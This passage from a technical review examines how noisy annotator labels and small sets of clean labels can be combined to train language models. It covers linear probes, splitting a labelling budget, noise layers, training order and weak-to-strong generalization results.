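The second stage can leave the student model frozen and train only a linear classifier, or *probe*, on its activations. Burns and colleagues trained such a probe on true labels. Training the student on noisy labels first raised the probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to fine-tuning the whole model on true labels.

The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of the student trained only on noisy labels. The student's activations must therefore have contained information about the truth that its answers didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues point to a similar result by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well enough for a linear classifier to find it.

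A probe has far fewer weights to fit than a full model, so it could suit a small clean set, but how well it works depends on what the frozen model already represents. When Smit and colleagues froze ordinary BERT and trained only its output layers on the expert labels, F1 was 0.286, compared with 0.705 when they trained every layer.

### Examples that contradict the annotator

A clean label has the most effect when it differs from the one the annotator would have given. It pushes the student's score with a strength proportional to 1 minus the probability the student assigns to that label. If the student gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.99 after the noisy stage, a clean label that is the opposite pushes the score 99 times as strongly as one that is the same.

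Clean labels that agree with the annotator can even strengthen its mistakes. A review that calls a film bad, correctly labelled "negative", fits both the true distinction between positive and negative reviews and the mistaken rule that the word "bad" always means criticism. A clean set made up only of such reviews contains no examples that would correct a student that has learned the rule.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples whose labels matched the noisy ones. Performance was best when about half matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. Using only examples whose two labels differed still worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on question-type classification.

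In a random sample of clean labels, the share that contradict the annotator's labels is roughly the noise rate. The rules in this study were right on only 55% to 81% of examples in several datasets, so 100 clean labels would include about 19 to 45 contradictions. With an annotator that is right 95% of the time, they would include only about five. Such an annotator also makes fewer mistakes that need correcting, but a rare systematic error might not appear in the clean sample at all.

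### Dividing a labelling budget

If clean labels cost more than noisy ones, the developer also has to decide how many of each to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this with two-option questions in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. A half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supplied the noisy labels, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained first on these and then on clean labels. A noisy label cost a tenth as much as a clean one. The table shows the best split for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

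| Budget, in clean labels | Noisy share of the labels bought | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A very small budget buys too few clean labels for the student to learn the task, so it is better spent on ten times as many noisy ones. Once the student has learned most of what it can from noisy labels, the rest of the money is better spent on clean ones. With a budget that would buy 257 clean labels, the best division was roughly 130 clean labels and 1,200 noisy ones. With a budget for several thousand clean labels, the developer can do without noisy ones.

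Mallen and Belrose also tried using the clean labels on the examples for which the student's probability was closest to 0.5 after the noisy stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, which is within the variation between runs, and made no difference at the other budgets. Choosing by uncertainty may miss systematic errors. A student that has learned the keyword program's rule labels double negatives as criticism with high confidence, so this method would seldom select them.

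Placing two noisily labelled examples in the prompt during training helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65. Using clean labels for these examples instead made little difference. The examples probably serve mainly to show the model what the task is.

Larger models needed fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even 1,024 clean examples did not reliably bring out the ability of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's ability. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten examples, but that result is harder to interpret because OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the model's earlier training may have helped. If the pattern holds for newer models, noisy labels will be worth buying only when the budget for clean ones is very small.

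### The limit of using clean labels only to choose

Li and Cai calculated when noisy annotators plus a few clean labels beat clean labels alone. Their result applies when the inputs are normally distributed and the student is linear in the labels. They use the clean labels only to decide how much weight to give each annotator.

Suppose there are five annotators, so the developer has to estimate four weights, and that learning the task from clean labels alone means estimating about 100 numbers. Let the clean labels have random variation of size 1, and let the best combination of annotators leave an error of 0.2. With n clean labels, the errors are roughly

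with annotators: 0.2 + 1.2 × 4/(n − 5)

clean labels alone: at least 100/n

At n = 100 clean labels, the error is 0.25 with the annotators and at least 1 without them. At n = 1,000, it is about 0.2 with the annotators and could be as low as 0.1 without them. The error with the annotators equals the lowest possible error without them near 480 clean labels.

The first error never drops below 0.2, because the clean labels are used only to choose among the annotators' answers, not to correct them. Training the student further on the clean labels could remove this limit, but Li and Cai's calculation doesn't cover that.

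### Evidence on putting clean labels first

The closest test of training on clean labels first is from 2018, before large pretrained models were common. Hedderich and Klakow trained a small network to find names in English news. They used between 407 and 20,362 words with clean labels, plus other words with noisy labels from their name lists. Training began with one pass over the clean words, then alternated between noisy and clean passes.

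Without any correction for noise, adding the noisy words made the network worse than clean labels alone for the two smallest clean sets and better for the four larger ones. Hedderich and Klakow then inserted a *noise layer*, which converts the network's prediction of the true label into a prediction of the noisy one:

probability of noisy label j = sum over true labels i of (probability of i) × (chance that the annotator turns i into j)

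Suppose the lists miss 70% of people's names, and the network gives a word a 0.95 probability of being a person's name and 0.05 of not being a name. If the lists label the word "not a name", ordinary training gives a loss of 3.0. The noise layer gives that label a probability of 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.715, so the loss is only 0.34 and the label does little to change the network's prediction.

With small clean sets, this method scored more than ten F1 points higher than either training on clean labels alone or mixing in noisy labels without correction. It worked much better when Hedderich and Klakow estimated the annotator's error rates from the clean words before training, so the clean labels helped partly by providing information about the annotator's mistakes. Adding noisy text raised F1 until each noisy pass was about five times the size of the clean one, after which adding more lowered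 it. All versions started with a clean pass, so the experiment can't show whether starting that way mattered.

A more recent two-stage method uses the opposite order. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) first train the student on all of a smaller model's labels, then on a subset chosen by a separate model that has learned to favour answers on which the student and the smaller model agree. The labels in the second stage are therefore cleaner than those in the first, but none come from experts.

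With a half-billion-parameter annotator, this raised the PGR from about 0.3 to 0.5 across eight tasks, including arithmetic and logical reasoning. It still beat ordinary training when the student had 72 billion parameters. Students that skipped the first stage and trained only on the selected labels did worse in every comparison. This suggests that training on a broad set of noisy labels first helps prepare a student for cleaner ones, but the students that skipped that stage also trained on fewer examples. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the stages in reverse order.

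Some research outside labelling puts the clean data first. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) trains an image model for 140 epochs on denoised images and then for 60 on the noisy ones. The noise is in the images, and this stage of training uses no labels. Ending with noisy images makes sense there because the finished model has to work on them, but a model trained on noisy labels has to predict the true labels, which is a reason to end with clean ones.

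Rahman and colleagues also used clean data first, giving Llama worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but on their own these solutions didn't help when most of the answer key was wrong. None of these studies trained otherwise identical student models in both orders.

### Harder tasks and scarcer labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, argue that noisy labels looked weak in 2023 because the test tasks were too easy. They repeated the comparison on six of the earlier datasets and got similar results. On four of them, training on fewer than 200 clean labels alone matched training on noisy labels and then the same number of clean ones.

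They then tried tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialised content. On bank customers' questions and on product reviews, training on clean labels alone took more than 1,000 examples to catch up. The table shows results on three other tasks, measured by F1 for contract terms and by accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Clean labels | Clean only | Noisy, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract terms | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
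| Unfair contract terms | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 1,016 | 88.3 | 88.2 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. The bank questions fall into 77 classes, so 1,000 clean labels are only 13 per class. On the chemical relations and voice requests, the benefit of the noisy labels had also nearly vanished with 800 to 1,000 clean ones.

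The evidence from the contract terms is stronger. More than 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 typical sentences contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Rules written by a law student could find many more in the unlabelled text. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because their writers studied some clean examples that were not given to the models trained only on clean labels. The writers had 24 such examples for the contract terms and 250 for several other tasks.

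Better rules also make the noisy stage more useful. Zhang and colleagues revised the rules for chemical relations with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, which raised the share of correct labels from 55% to 63%. Training on clean labels alone then needed about 1,600 examples to match the F1 of training that included the noisy stage, up from about 800.

Noisy labels may also be more useful in languages with weaker pretrained models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only English. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated the voice requests into English so that they could reuse English rules. For Norwegian, they assumed that only a fifth of the unlabelled text was available and translated English examples to replace the rest. Training on clean labels alone took more than 1,500 examples to match the results obtained with noisy labels in Norwegian, compared with more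 than 1,000 in Chinese and Japanese.

Sometimes even a small clean set is impractical to collect. Szczecina and colleagues raise this objection for very large datasets and for fields with few resources. Mallen and Belrose give the example of software with subtle security flaws, which experts can label only at great expense. Weak-to-strong experiments simulate a future problem in which no expert could reliably label the hardest examples.

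Clean labels on other questions may still help in such cases, as they helped the filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to remove wrong labels. But all the test questions had known answers, so it is unclear whether such a filter would work on questions that experts can't answer.
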